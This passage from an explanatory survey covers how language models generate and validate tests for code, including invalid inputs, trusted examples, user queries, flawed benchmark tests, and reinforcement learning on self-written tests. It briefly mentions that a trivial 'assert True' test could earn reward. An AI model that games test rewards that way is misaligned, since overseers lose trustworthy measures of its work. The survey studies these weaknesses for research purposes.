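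Suppose instead that the model misreads the problem as having the mechanics work one after another. The brute-force program will add up the four times instead of taking the longest, and its best division will need 49 minutes. An efficient program based on the same misreading will also return 49, even though its algorithm is completely different. ALGO partly protects against this by generating new reference programs until one passes all the examples that the problem's author gave in the statement.

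Newer systems use the same idea. *CP-Agent* (2026), an agent for programming contests, prompts a model to write a brute-force C++ program, prioritizing clarity and correctness over speed. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to solve a card-game problem directly but wrote a working brute-force program. For inputs of up to ten cards, its outputs all matched the contest website's. This one example does not show how often newer models write correct reference programs.

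### Inputs outside the task

Properties, metamorphic relations and program comparisons all assume that the inputs are valid. The `sort_array` docstring specifies non-negative integers, but an input generator might produce [0.5, 3, 2]. The first and last elements add up to 2.5, which is neither even nor odd. A program that sorts in descending order if the sum is even, and in ascending order otherwise, will return the list in ascending order. One that sorts in ascending order if the sum is odd, and in descending order otherwise, will return it in descending order. The programs disagree on this list even though both are correct for every valid one.

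A test that saves the first program's output for this list will reject the second program, and the rejection will look as if the test caught a bug. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this distorts research on test generation. It audits a common shortcut, in which researchers run each generated input on one program that a contest website has accepted and treat its output as correct.

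The researchers used contest problems with real correct and faulty submissions, and two small Qwen models wrote the tests. For each problem, one accepted program supplied the expected outputs, and an automatic procedure selected up to three tests that detected many faulty programs. The researchers then froze the selection and ran the tests on the other accepted programs. If any of these programs failed on a test or gave a different output, they removed that test without replacing it. Freezing the selection matters because a procedure with access to the later results would choose other tests.

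Liang and colleagues applied this audit to a method that makes six small automatic changes to the model's inputs, in the hope of finding better ones. The first three result columns show how many percentage points more of the faulty programs the tests detected with these changes than without them. The last column compares the method with two extra calls to the model, which gave the same number of possible inputs:

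| Problems and model | One accepted program | Two | All | Advantage of extra calls, after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| Development set, Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 | 9.7 |
| External set, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| External set, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.6 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

With one accepted program, the automatic changes seemed to help a great deal, but adding a second program removed most of that gain. Asking the model for new inputs worked considerably better.

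To find out why the tests failed the audit, two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 of the rejected inputs. They saw the problem statement, the examples and the input, but not the programs' outputs or each other's judgments. After weighting the sample to represent all the rejected inputs, Liang and colleagues estimate that both reviewers would call 94.4% of them invalid and 3.6% valid. Both reviewers considered 18 of the 300 inputs valid, and for 13 of those, the outputs they worked out supported the original expected output. The audit had therefore removed some good tests because another accepted program was wrong or ran out of time.

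The model's own expected outputs would have been a poor alternative. On inputs from the external set where all three accepted programs agreed, Qwen2.5's expected outputs matched the programs' outputs only 27.8% of the time, and Qwen3.5's matched 50.1% of the time.

The audit also covered a three-round process in which the model was told which faulty programs its earlier inputs had detected. Liang and colleagues compared this feedback with a placebo that gave a similar amount of feedback but randomly reassigned the detected faults to inputs. On the external set, real feedback was 0.1 points better than the placebo for one model and 0.5 points worse for the other. On a third set of problems, it was 2.0 and 0.3 points better, but the larger gain vanished when the researchers equalized the number of usable inputs. They consider the value of the detailed feedback unresolved. The comparison does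 show that improvement over several rounds need not come from what the model learns by running its tests.

Liang and colleagues conclude that an expected output obtained by running code can be "internally consistent yet semantically unsafe" if the task does not allow the input. This can happen even when several programs agree on the output. Given [−3, 2, 5], most correct versions of `sort_array` will return [5, 2, −3], since −3 + 5 is even. The docstring equally allows a version that raises an error for negative numbers, but that version would fail a test that expects [5, 2, −3]. The reviewers saw only inputs on which an accepted program had failed or disagreed, so the audit does not measure how often programs agree on invalid inputs.

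Some tools use the program itself to decide whether an input is valid. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) compares a candidate program with a trusted reference on about 1,000 generated inputs. Running the programs detected 92% of the independently written candidates that differed from the reference, while three language models that only read the code detected 51% to 82%. DIFUZZI treats an input as valid if the reference finishes normally. Only eight of 459,000 inputs failed this test, but this is weak evidence that the rest were valid, since many programs accept values that their task excludes. For example, `sort_by_ends` would accept both [0.5, 3, 2] and [−3, 2, 5].

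A test can also miss a fault by ignoring errors. In one test from Naziri and colleagues, the agent discarded every query that PostgreSQL rejected, so the test could not have detected a fault that made PostgreSQL reject a valid query.

A separate validator avoids both problems. *Solvita* (2026), a system for programming contests, has a model write one program to generate inputs and another to check them against the problem statement. This should catch many generator mistakes, such as producing a number above the stated limit. But the model writes both programs from the same statement, so if it misunderstands which inputs the task allows, both programs may contain the same error.

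## Information from outside the model: examples, users and human-written tests

A model that misreads one sentence of a task can write an input generator, a validator, a program and tests that all agree with each other. In `sort_array`, the incorrect reading, which adds up the whole list, is as self-consistent as the correct one. Generating more tests cannot decide between them, since the passing matrix can be the same whichever reading the author meant. Choosing requires information about the author's intention, though a very small amount can be enough.

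### One trusted answer

If the author gives the correct output for [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5], it doesn't show which reading is right, because `sort_by_ends` and `sort_by_total` both return that list. If the author instead gives the correct output for [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6], which is the descending list, the reading behind `sort_by_total` must be wrong, because only `sort_by_ends` returns it.

In the earlier hypothetical example, 60 of 100 programs misread the task, and the 500 generated tests favoured those 60. One trusted answer, on an input where the two groups give different outputs, rules out all 60. It also exposes the 150 wrong tests, because the 40 remaining programs fail all of them.

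The choice of input matters more than the number of answers. If a share *s* of the valid inputs separates two readings, *n* trusted answers on random inputs all fail to separate them with probability

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

The two readings of `sort_array` give different outputs on about half of all lists, so answers for five random lists would fail to distinguish them only about 3% of the time. But the wrong `prime_length` programs from the CodeT study fail only on strings of length one. If one input in 100 is such a string, answers for five random inputs would miss the error 95% of the time.

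A computer can find an input on which the candidate programs disagree by comparing their outputs, as in differential testing. Somebody who knows what the author wanted is needed only to supply the correct output for that input.

An answer that does not distinguish between two readings can still expose other faults. For example, a program that always sorts in descending order returns the right list for the seven numbers but fails the example with six.

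### Examples in the task statement

The easiest trusted answers to obtain are the examples that many task statements already contain. Silva and Perera (2026) present *BACE* (Bayesian Anchored Co-Evolution), a code generator that uses the one to three examples in each problem statement as anchors. A language model writes 10 programs and 20 tests, then revises them over ten rounds. BACE gives every program and every generated test a belief, an estimated probability that it is correct, which starts at 0.2. The belief for the examples is fixed at practically 1.

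In each round, BACE does the following:

1. It runs all the programs on all the tests and examples.
2. It updates its beliefs about the programs using the examples.
3. It updates its beliefs about the generated tests, giving more weight to the results of programs it considers credible.
4. It updates its beliefs about the programs again, using the generated tests.
5. The model writes new tests in one round and new programs in the next, for example by repairing a program that failed a credible test.

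At the end, BACE returns the program with the highest belief.

B4 assumes that a correct program never passes a wrong test. BACE allows for this with probability α = 0.1. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability β = 0.2 and a wrong test with probability γ = 0.25. If *b* is the belief in a test, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by

(*b* + α(1 − *b*)) / (β*b* + γ(1 − *b*)).

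For a new generated test with *b* = 0.2, the factor is about 1.17. For an example from the problem statement, *b* is 1 and the factor is 1/0.2 = 5, so one example counts for as much as ten new tests. These figures ignore that BACE can also shrink each update. If a program fails an example, the belief in that program drops to zero. If the belief in a generated test falls below about 16%, passing that test lowers the belief in a program.

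Silva and Perera set these probabilities by trying different values. Cai notes that ZeroCoder, a training method, instead adjusts B4's settings on a small set of problems with known answers.

The factor of 5 is too large when programs can pass an example under either reading. A whole-list program will always pass the six-number example, so passing is no evidence that its reading is correct, but BACE would still raise its belief in the program from 20% to 56%. Its belief in the correct programs would rise just as much. The choice between the two groups would then depend on the generated tests, which have all the weaknesses of a vote. With the seven-number example as an anchor, belief in every whole-list program would drop to zero.

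BACE also searches for inputs that separate programs with the same test results. The model writes a script that generates inputs, and when two programs' outputs differ on one of them, BACE saves that input twice, once with each program's output as the expected value. At least one of these tests is wrong, and Silva and Perera rely on the belief updates to remove it. That is reasonable if the examples have already provided evidence against one of the programs. Otherwise, BACE has found a useful input but has no reliable way to determine the correct output.

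With GPT-OSS-120b, BACE solved 72.5% of 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 57.5% for a single attempt and 67.5% for CodeSIM, which plans from the examples without generating tests. AgentCoder, which treats its generated tests as correct, solved 52.1%, fewer than the single attempt. With GPT-5 mini, BACE's lead over CodeSIM was 2.5 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

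Silva and Perera also tested parts of the system on the 37 hard problems, again with GPT-OSS-120b:

| Method | Problems solved, in percent |
|---|---|
| One program | 26.1 |
| Several programs, filtered by the examples | 29.7 |
| The same, ranked by generated tests | 33.3 |
| Repeated revision, guided by the examples | 41.4 |
| The same, with a fixed set of generated tests | 44.1 |
| BACE, which also revises the tests | 49.6 |

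Generated tests added about eight points, or three problems, to what revision achieved with the examples alone, but results varied by several points between runs. Every method after the first used the examples, so the experiment does not show how BACE would do without them.

### Asking the user

If the statement has no suitable example, a tool can ask the user for one. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) presented TiCoder, an early system of this kind. The paper's main example is a function that should return true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". This could mean exactly two sequences or any number. TiCoder asks the user whether the function should return true for `aa_bb_cc`. If the user answers no, TiCoder removes the programs that allow three sequences.

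TiCoder first has a model write 100 programs and 50 tests, then runs them all. It also makes new tests by replacing an expected output with what one of the programs returns. For each test, let *G*⁺ be the programs that pass and *G*⁻ those that return a different output, leaving out crashes. TiCoder asks about the test with the highest value of

min(|*G*⁺|, |*G*⁻|) / max(|*G*⁺|, |*G*⁻|).

The value is 1 if the test splits the programs in half and 0 if they all give the same result. In the 60/40 example, a test with the six-number list and the ascending output scores 0, because every program passes it. A test with the seven-number list scores 40/60, or about 0.67, so TiCoder would ask about that test first.

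The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined". TiCoder removes the programs that fail the test after a "yes" and removes those that pass it after a "no", so a test with a wrong expected output is no longer harmful. For example, if TiCoder proposes the ascending list for the seven numbers, a "no" removes all the whole-list programs. "Undefined" is for inputs outside the task, such as the square root of −4, and removes nothing. At the end, the user receives the approved tests and the remaining programs.

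Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder with code-davinci-002. They used each benchmark's reference solution to answer the questions in place of a user:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random program, no questions | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Their version of CodeT, no questions | 63.7 | 58.5 |
| TiCoder, one question | 70.7 | 55.3 |
| TiCoder, five questions | 85.9 | 84.5 |
| TiCoder, five questions chosen at random | 71.9 | 57.8 |

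In the last row, five random questions helped hardly more than one well-chosen question, which shows how much the choice of input matters. On HumanEval, a single answer was slightly less useful than CodeT's vote.

TiCoder can find a separating input only if its programs disagree. If all 100 programs reflect the same misreading of the task, every test has a score of 0, and TiCoder cannot rank the question that would expose the error above the others.

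A reference solution also answers every question correctly, whereas a person can make mistakes or get tired. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) therefore ran a study with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Each short task came with five programs, four faulty ones written by a model and a correct one from the benchmark. Participants had to pick the correct program or say that none was correct. They chose once without help, once after judging two proposed tests, and once after supplying the outputs for two tests. TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

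Participants were right 40% of the time without help, 84% when they judged tests and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Both methods reduced the mental effort participants reported, and neither made the task significantly slower.

In one task, the goal was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of the participants who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3, overlooking the words "starting from 0". Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a proposed 3. The participants had not written the task, so they could misread it, as a model can. A real user knows what they want but may still work out an output incorrectly.

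A wrong answer from a user does more damage in TiCoder than a wrong generated test does in a vote, because the wrong answer removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question. A system could also treat each answer as strong but fallible evidence. If a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a correct answer favours the correct reading by 19 to one. In the 60/40 example, this would raise the probability of that reading from 40% to about 93% without removing any programs.

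*Intent Formalization* (2026), a more recent account of this line of work, gives a simpler example. A user asks for the shared elements of two lists without saying whether repeated elements count, so the result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 3] could be [1] or [1, 1]. The user can resolve this by rejecting a single test that expects [1, 1]. The paper describes the 15 participants in the user study as professional developers, although more than half were academics.

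### Writing a more exact specification

A specification can settle such questions before anyone writes code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, a study from July 2026, measured how much a specification improves tests. The researchers wrote short task descriptions, called tickets, that omitted some of the required behaviour, and a list of rules that included it. Claude models wrote programs from the tickets alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the programs, and the researchers used a separate set of human-written tests to determine which programs were correct.

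Of 48 programs for the eight main tasks, 30 were faulty. The number that the tests caught depended on what the test writer received:

| Material for the test writer | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to list the required behaviours first | 2 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
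| Ticket and rules, written as a paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket and rules, with one test per rule | 30 |

One task was `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, which limits a number to a given range. The rules require an error if `lo` is greater than `hi`, but the ticket does not mention this case. A program that returns a number there is faulty only because of the unstated rule. A test writer cannot reliably guess such a rule, so the table mostly measures the value of the missing information. In the main comparison, the programming model never receives the rules, though having them might have prevented many of the faults.

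The rules also reduced false alarms. On three further tasks, tests written from the ticket with the edge-case instruction wrongly failed correct programs in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. When the reference programs came from Python's standard library, the rates were 68% and 0%.

Some of these false alarms concern inputs the task doesn't cover. One function converts a positive integer to a spreadsheet column name, and in three runs the model expected an error for 0. The reference solution returns an empty string, so the test counted as wrong. But a correct program could reasonably do either, since 0 is not a positive integer.

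The benefit depends on having the right rules. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught six faulty programs instead of 30, although the remaining tests were accurate. When they instead added a wrong rule, under which a fault counted as correct behavior, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rule was also on the list, but about 17% of the expected outputs were wrong. If the wrong rule had replaced the correct one, the tests would probably have missed the fault.

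A model can draft most of the roughly five rules per task, but it tends to restate the ticket and leave out the rules for unstated error conditions, which are the ones that catch the faults. The study concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human, because the hard part is knowing how the program should behave in unusual cases. Sometimes that behavior is already documented. For six tasks based on published standards, such as the checksum in a book's ISBN, tests written from the rules caught every fault, while tests written from the ticket with the edge-case instruction caught 32%.

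The models made no mistakes in 45 programs for eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, so a better specification could not have exposed any errors. The gain is specific to small functions with incomplete descriptions.

### Human-written tests that reject correct code

Human-written tests also bring in information from outside the model, but they can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified takes issues from real software projects and checks a model's solutions with tests from the same projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

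OpenAI chose problems with many failures, where false alarms are most likely, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 problems are 27.6% of the set, so the audit found flawed tests in about 16% of all the problems. That is still a high share for a benchmark that OpenAI created in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier version.

A developer who fixes a bug often writes the test at the same time, knowing every detail of the fix. The test may then depend on a detail that isn't in the issue, such as the name of a new function, so another solution can meet every requirement in the issue and still fail. A similar mistake happens when a model writes tests after seeing the code, but in the developer's case the code is correct and the test is too specific.

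OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, as a replacement. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the broken tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

The 30% figure is an estimate for all the public tasks and covers several kinds of problem, including tests that are too weak, so it is not directly comparable to the 59.4%. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, human reviewers found that 9.4% of tasks had tests with too little coverage, while AI agents flagged only 4.1%.

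### Human-written tests that accept wrong code

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, looked for wrong code that passes a project's own tests. They took 212 small changes from eight open-source C projects and asked three models to reproduce each one. The prompt included the developer's description of the change and the file to edit. The researchers ran the project's test suite where they could, and two doctoral students independently inspected every patch (the model's proposed change). These are GPT-4o's results for five of the projects:

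| Project | Patches that passed the test suite | Patches judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 56 of 56 | 10 of 75 |
| wolfSSL (encryption) | 17 of 17 | 3 of 22 |
| Collections-C (data structures) | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| jansson (JSON data) | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Bison (parser generator) | 5 of 20 | 10 of 24 |

The two columns have different totals because some changes had no test suite that the researchers could run. At least 46 of the 56 FFmpeg patches that passed were wrong, since only ten FFmpeg patches were correct. Across the seven projects with tests, GPT-4o's patches passed 124 suites, but only 60 patches were correct, so at least half of those that passed were wrong.

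Chong and colleagues explain that developers often commit a fix without adding a test for it. The existing tests then check only behaviour that the fix should not change. Eight of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches changed nothing, and unchanged code normally passes any test it passed before. These suites may be good at detecting new bugs, but they contain no input that distinguishes the old behaviour from the requested behaviour.

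The success rates are probably out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two models were small, and each model had only one attempt. Some descriptions were extremely short, such as "Fix a use after free". The tests are weak whichever model writes the patches, although a better model would write fewer wrong patches for them to miss.

In Bison, at least one correct patch seems to have failed the tests. The reviewers judged ten patches correct, but only five passed, and at most four of the other five could have lacked a test suite. The reviewers may have been wrong about any patch that failed.

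Sometimes the human sources contradict each other. According to its description, a new jansson function should return 0 if its input is not a JSON object. All three models followed the description, but the developer's own code returned −1. A test based on either source would reject a program that followed the other, so the developer would have to say which behavior was intended.

Finding both kinds of faulty test requires looking at both failures and passes. OpenAI's February audit started from failures, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct code and unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code. Chong and colleagues inspected patches that had passed, which is where wrong code accepted by the tests would appear. A test that is too strict needs a looser assertion, or the task description needs the missing detail. A test suite that is too weak needs another input with a trusted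 output. Before asking a model for code, a developer can check for this weakness by running the tests on the unchanged program. If they all pass, none of them tests for the requested change.

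## Training models on tests they write

A wrong expected output can make CodeT return a wrong program for one problem, but it doesn't change the model, so the next problem is unaffected. When developers train a model on test results, the same kind of error changes the model. If that model also writes the tests for the next round of training, those tests may get worse too.

Developers use test results to train models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for a problem, and the training software turns each program's test results into a number called the reward. It then adjusts the model so that programs with high rewards become more likely. Developers can also use the tests as a filter, keeping the generated programs that pass and training a model to imitate them. Both methods need tests for thousands of problems, and paying people to write that many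 is expensive.

### A reward that favours the misreading

Many current methods compare each program with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. If program *i* has the reward *r*ᵢ and the group's mean reward is *r̄*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*.

A group-relative update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

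In the earlier hypothetical example, 60% of the programs misread the task and pass 400 of 500 generated tests, while the correct programs pass 350. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.76:

| Programs | Share | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 60% | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Correct reading | 40% | 0.70 | −0.06 |

The update therefore trains the model to misread the task more often. Many versions also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.049 here, which gives +0.82 and −1.22. When there are only two different rewards, these values depend on the 60/40 split and not on the size of the gap, so a lead of one test would produce the same advantages as a lead of 50.

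Every program passes the 250 tests whose inputs do not separate the two readings, so differences in reward come only from the other 250, of which 150 follow the misreading. The advantages change sign when more than half of the tests on separating inputs follow the correct reading, even if most programs are still wrong. For example, if 150 of those 250 tests followed the correct reading, the correct programs would have a reward of 0.80 and an advantage of +0.06.

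The effect of a trusted test depends on how developers use it in the reward. If they add one trusted test on a separating input to the other 500, the misreading programs still pass more tests than the correct ones, 400 to 351. If they set the reward to zero for any program that fails the trusted test, the correct programs keep their reward of 0.70, the mean reward falls to 0.28, and the correct programs' advantage becomes +0.42.

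Repeated updates can make the error harder to undo. Suppose the first updates raise the share of the model's tests that contain the misreading from 60% to 70%. The rewards become 0.85 for programs with the misreading and 0.65 for correct ones, so the gap doubles. If 90% of the programs eventually contain the misreading, a group of eight will have no correct program 43% of the time. All eight programs in such a group get the same reward, and the update has no correct program to favour.

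Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general condition from the same assumptions as B4. As before, θᵧ is the share of correct tests, and a wrong program passes a correct test with probability θ₁ and an incorrect one with probability θ₀. The expected reward of a correct program minus that of a wrong one is

μ = θᵧ(1 − θ₁) − (1 − θᵧ)θ₀.

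If μ is positive, the chance of ranking a correct program above a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. In the example, 70% of the expected outputs are right, θ₁ is 250/350 and θ₀ is 1, so μ is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Because μ is negative, more tests of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more likely.

Solving for θᵧ shows how accurate the tests have to be:

θᵧ > θ₀ / (1 − θ₁ + θ₀).

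If errors are mostly accidental, say θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₀ = 0.02, the threshold is about 3%. So even a very inaccurate set of tests can give a useful reward, as long as wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests.

### CURE and its trusted tests

In CURE, a training method from Wang and colleagues, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and the training improves it at both tasks. They correctly describe CURE as needing no "ground-truth code", since it uses no reference solutions, but every training problem comes with trusted tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. The generated tests do not affect that reward, so the model gets no reward for writing programs that agree with its own tests.

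The trusted tests also determine the rewards for the generated ones. CURE treats a program as correct if it passes every trusted test. If a generated test accepts all the correct programs, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for every wrong program it accepts. Suppose a generated test for `sort_array` expects the seven-number list in ascending order. The correct programs, which add only the first and last elements, fail it, and the wrong ones, which add the whole list, pass, so its reward is negative. This works only if the model has written at least one correct program and the trusted tests include an input for which the correct and wrong programs return different results.

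CURE trained on 4,500 problems from CodeContests. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before and after training. The last column is the score when the model writes 16 programs and chooses the one that passes the most tests written by the model itself. The CodeContests row uses problems that were not used in training.

| Benchmark | Correct tests | Correct programs | Correct choice from 16 |
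|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| CodeForces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

The tests improved far more than the programs. Wang and colleagues also measured false passes after a shorter run of 100 training steps. Wrong programs passed 36.5% of the correct tests and 9.1% of the incorrect ones. When the reward only checked whether a test accepted all the correct programs, these rates were higher, at 42.2% and 14.7%, probably because that reward favours very easy tests.

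With rates of 36.5% and 9.1%, the threshold for useful tests is about 13%, and the trained model is well above that. But 9.1% is an average, so θ₀ could still be nearly 1 on a few problems, where the reward could push training in the wrong direction.

Another of their experiments did use generated tests to reward programs. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained for 150 steps on these rewards alone and improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. However, the tests came from a different model, a version of Qwen3-4B that CURE had already trained using trusted tests. The experiment shows that a good tester can replace trusted tests when training another model. Wang and colleagues leave training without any labelled data to future work.

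### ZeroCoder without trusted tests

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also removed the trusted tests. The model writes eight programs and eight tests per problem, and an interpreter runs them to produce the passing matrix. A selection rule, such as counting passes, CodeT or B4, then picks a group of programs to receive a reward of 1. The others get 0.

A test earns a reward if a randomly chosen program from the selected group passes it. It earns more if it detects mutants, which are copies of that program with small artificial faults. Without the mutant reward, a trivial test such as `assert True` would earn as much as a demanding one. Removing the mutant reward lowered the average programming score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 42.2% to 35.3%.

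In the 60/40 example, all of these selection rules would pick the misreading. The wrong programs would get a reward of 1 and the correct ones 0, giving them advantages of +0.4 and −0.6 respectively. The model would also be rewarded for writing tests that the wrong programs pass.

Before training, ZeroCoder discards problems whose passing matrix has a rank below two. The rank is the number of independent patterns of passes in the matrix. If all the programs and tests share the same misreading, every program passes every test and the rank is one. In the 60/40 example the two groups have different patterns, so the rank is two and ZeroCoder keeps the problem. The filter kept between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 APPS training problems, depending on the model.

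The next table shows average programming scores on LiveCodeBench, MBPP, CodeForces and the three difficulty levels of APPS. The ranges cover four selection rules.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Programs only, tests written beforehand | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Programs only, tests written during training | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
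| ZeroCoder, no labelled problems | 18.8–20.2 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.1–39.8 |
| ZeroCoder, dynamic B4 and ten labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Trusted solutions and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

Training the models only to write programs, using generated tests to judge them, made all three models slightly worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests were too weak to separate good programs from merely plausible ones, and that this problem grew as the programs improved. Performance improved when the model was also trained to write better tests.

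ZeroCoder's tests still contained many errors. After training with one version of B4, 75.2% of the 7B model's tests for LiveCodeBench were correct, down from 84.4%, although the share of mutants they detected rose from 6.2% to 20.1%. Training with CodeT instead raised test accuracy to 91.3%. Fan and colleagues also measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests for 300 training problems. With fixed selection rules, this share fluctuated and could rise during training. They call this selector drift and think it happens because the rules' assumptions stop fitting the model as it changes.

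Their remedy, Dynamic B4, needs ten problems with trusted solutions and tests. Before each training step, the model writes programs and tests for these problems, and the software tries B4 with 80 combinations of settings. It keeps the combination that chooses a correct program most often and uses it for that step's rewards. The ten problems also provide some rewards directly. As Cai points out, this procedure changes the programs and tests as well as B4's settings, so analyzing one fixed matrix is little help in judging how well the training works.

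The ten labelled problems seem to help, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For a fairer comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the fixed selection rules the same ten problems as a source of rewards. With these rewards, the 7B model scored between 35.0% and 37.4%, well below dynamic B4's 42.2%. But one version of B4 scored 37.1% with the labelled problems and 39.8% without them. Extra correct information is unlikely to lower a score that much, so chance probably moves these scores by a few points. The introductory and competition levels of APPS have only 60 problems each, and each level counts for a sixth of the average.

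Calibration cannot correct every misreading either. Ten problems can show how reliable the model's tests are in general, but not which reading of a different problem is right. In the 60/40 example, none of the 80 combinations would make B4 choose the correct programs.

### CoSPlay at test time

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves programs and tests together without training the model. It works on one problem at a time, so a mistake on one does not carry over to the next. The model first lists ways to solve the problem and ways each solution could fail, then writes 16 programs and 16 tests based on these ideas. For each test input, the model predicts the output four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three predictions agree.

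CoSPlay then runs up to five rounds of revision, each with four steps:

1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. It replaces the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all pass, and asks the model to repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that all programs or no programs pass.

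At the end, it chooses the program that passes the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on random inputs and favours the largest group with matching outputs.

These steps work well if most programs are right about the point in question. In the 60/40 example, they work against the correct reading, because 60% of the programs pass the tests with the wrong expected output and only 40% pass the tests that expose the misreading. Step 2 therefore removes a correct test, and in step 3 the model is asked to "repair" the correct programs so that they pass a wrong one. If the model does this, no program passes the remaining tests that expose the misreading, and step 4 replaces those as well. Hu and colleagues recognise that a test no program passes may be valid and expose a shared bug, so they keep such tests until the end of the round.

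They tested CoSPlay on 1,345 problems from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces. The figures are average percentages:

| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs | Correct final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.6 | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| The same with CoSPlay | 78.3 | 23.3 | 33.2 |
| CURE's 7B model | 54.9 | 22.5 | 32.9 |
| CURE's 7B model with CoSPlay | 78.3 | 27.7 | 38.6 |

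With CoSPlay, which used no trusted tests or solutions, the untrained model matched the one that CURE had trained on 4,500 problems. CoSPlay also helped stronger models, though less, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 65.7% to 68.2%.

The rise in test accuracy from 14.6% to 78.3% is less impressive than it looks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the predictions to agree can remove useful tests, because the inputs most likely to expose a fault often have outputs that are hard to work out. On CodeForces, 85.0% of the 7B model's final tests were correct, but only 16.8% of the programs it finally chose were correct. The model had probably often written no correct program to choose from, but many of the correct tests may also have been too easy to reject the wrong programs.

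### Agreement as a filter for training data

*rStar-Coder* (2025) uses agreement to build a training set instead of a reward. It starts with 37,754 problems that experts wrote for programming contests and similar sites, each with a reference solution. GPT-4o uses these to generate about 1.57 million new problems, which have no trusted answers.

GPT-4o also wrote an input generator and a validator for each problem. Another model, QWQ-32B, wrote 16 solutions, and an interpreter ran them on at least 50 inputs. If enough solutions gave the same outputs on every input, a step called mutual verification accepted both the outputs and the solutions that produced them. The minimum was usually 60% of the solutions, but 40% for problems based on difficult Codeforces ones. About 381,000 of the new problems passed.

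In an accuracy check on 64 of the expert-written problems, the majority output matched the reference solution's output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, it was right 12.7% of the time. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a similar accuracy of 94.7% for a voting method on TACO, another collection of programming problems.

About 100 outputs (3.2%) were wrong, which is roughly the number of inputs for two of the 64 problems. The errors could therefore be scattered across the problems, or they could come from two problems that most of the solutions got wrong. Experts wrote these 64 problems for other people to solve. The problems that GPT-4o invented may be less clear, so 96.8% is not a reliable estimate for them. If 10 of 16 solutions share a misreading, they pass the 60% minimum, and the training set would then pair the problem with a solution to a different task.

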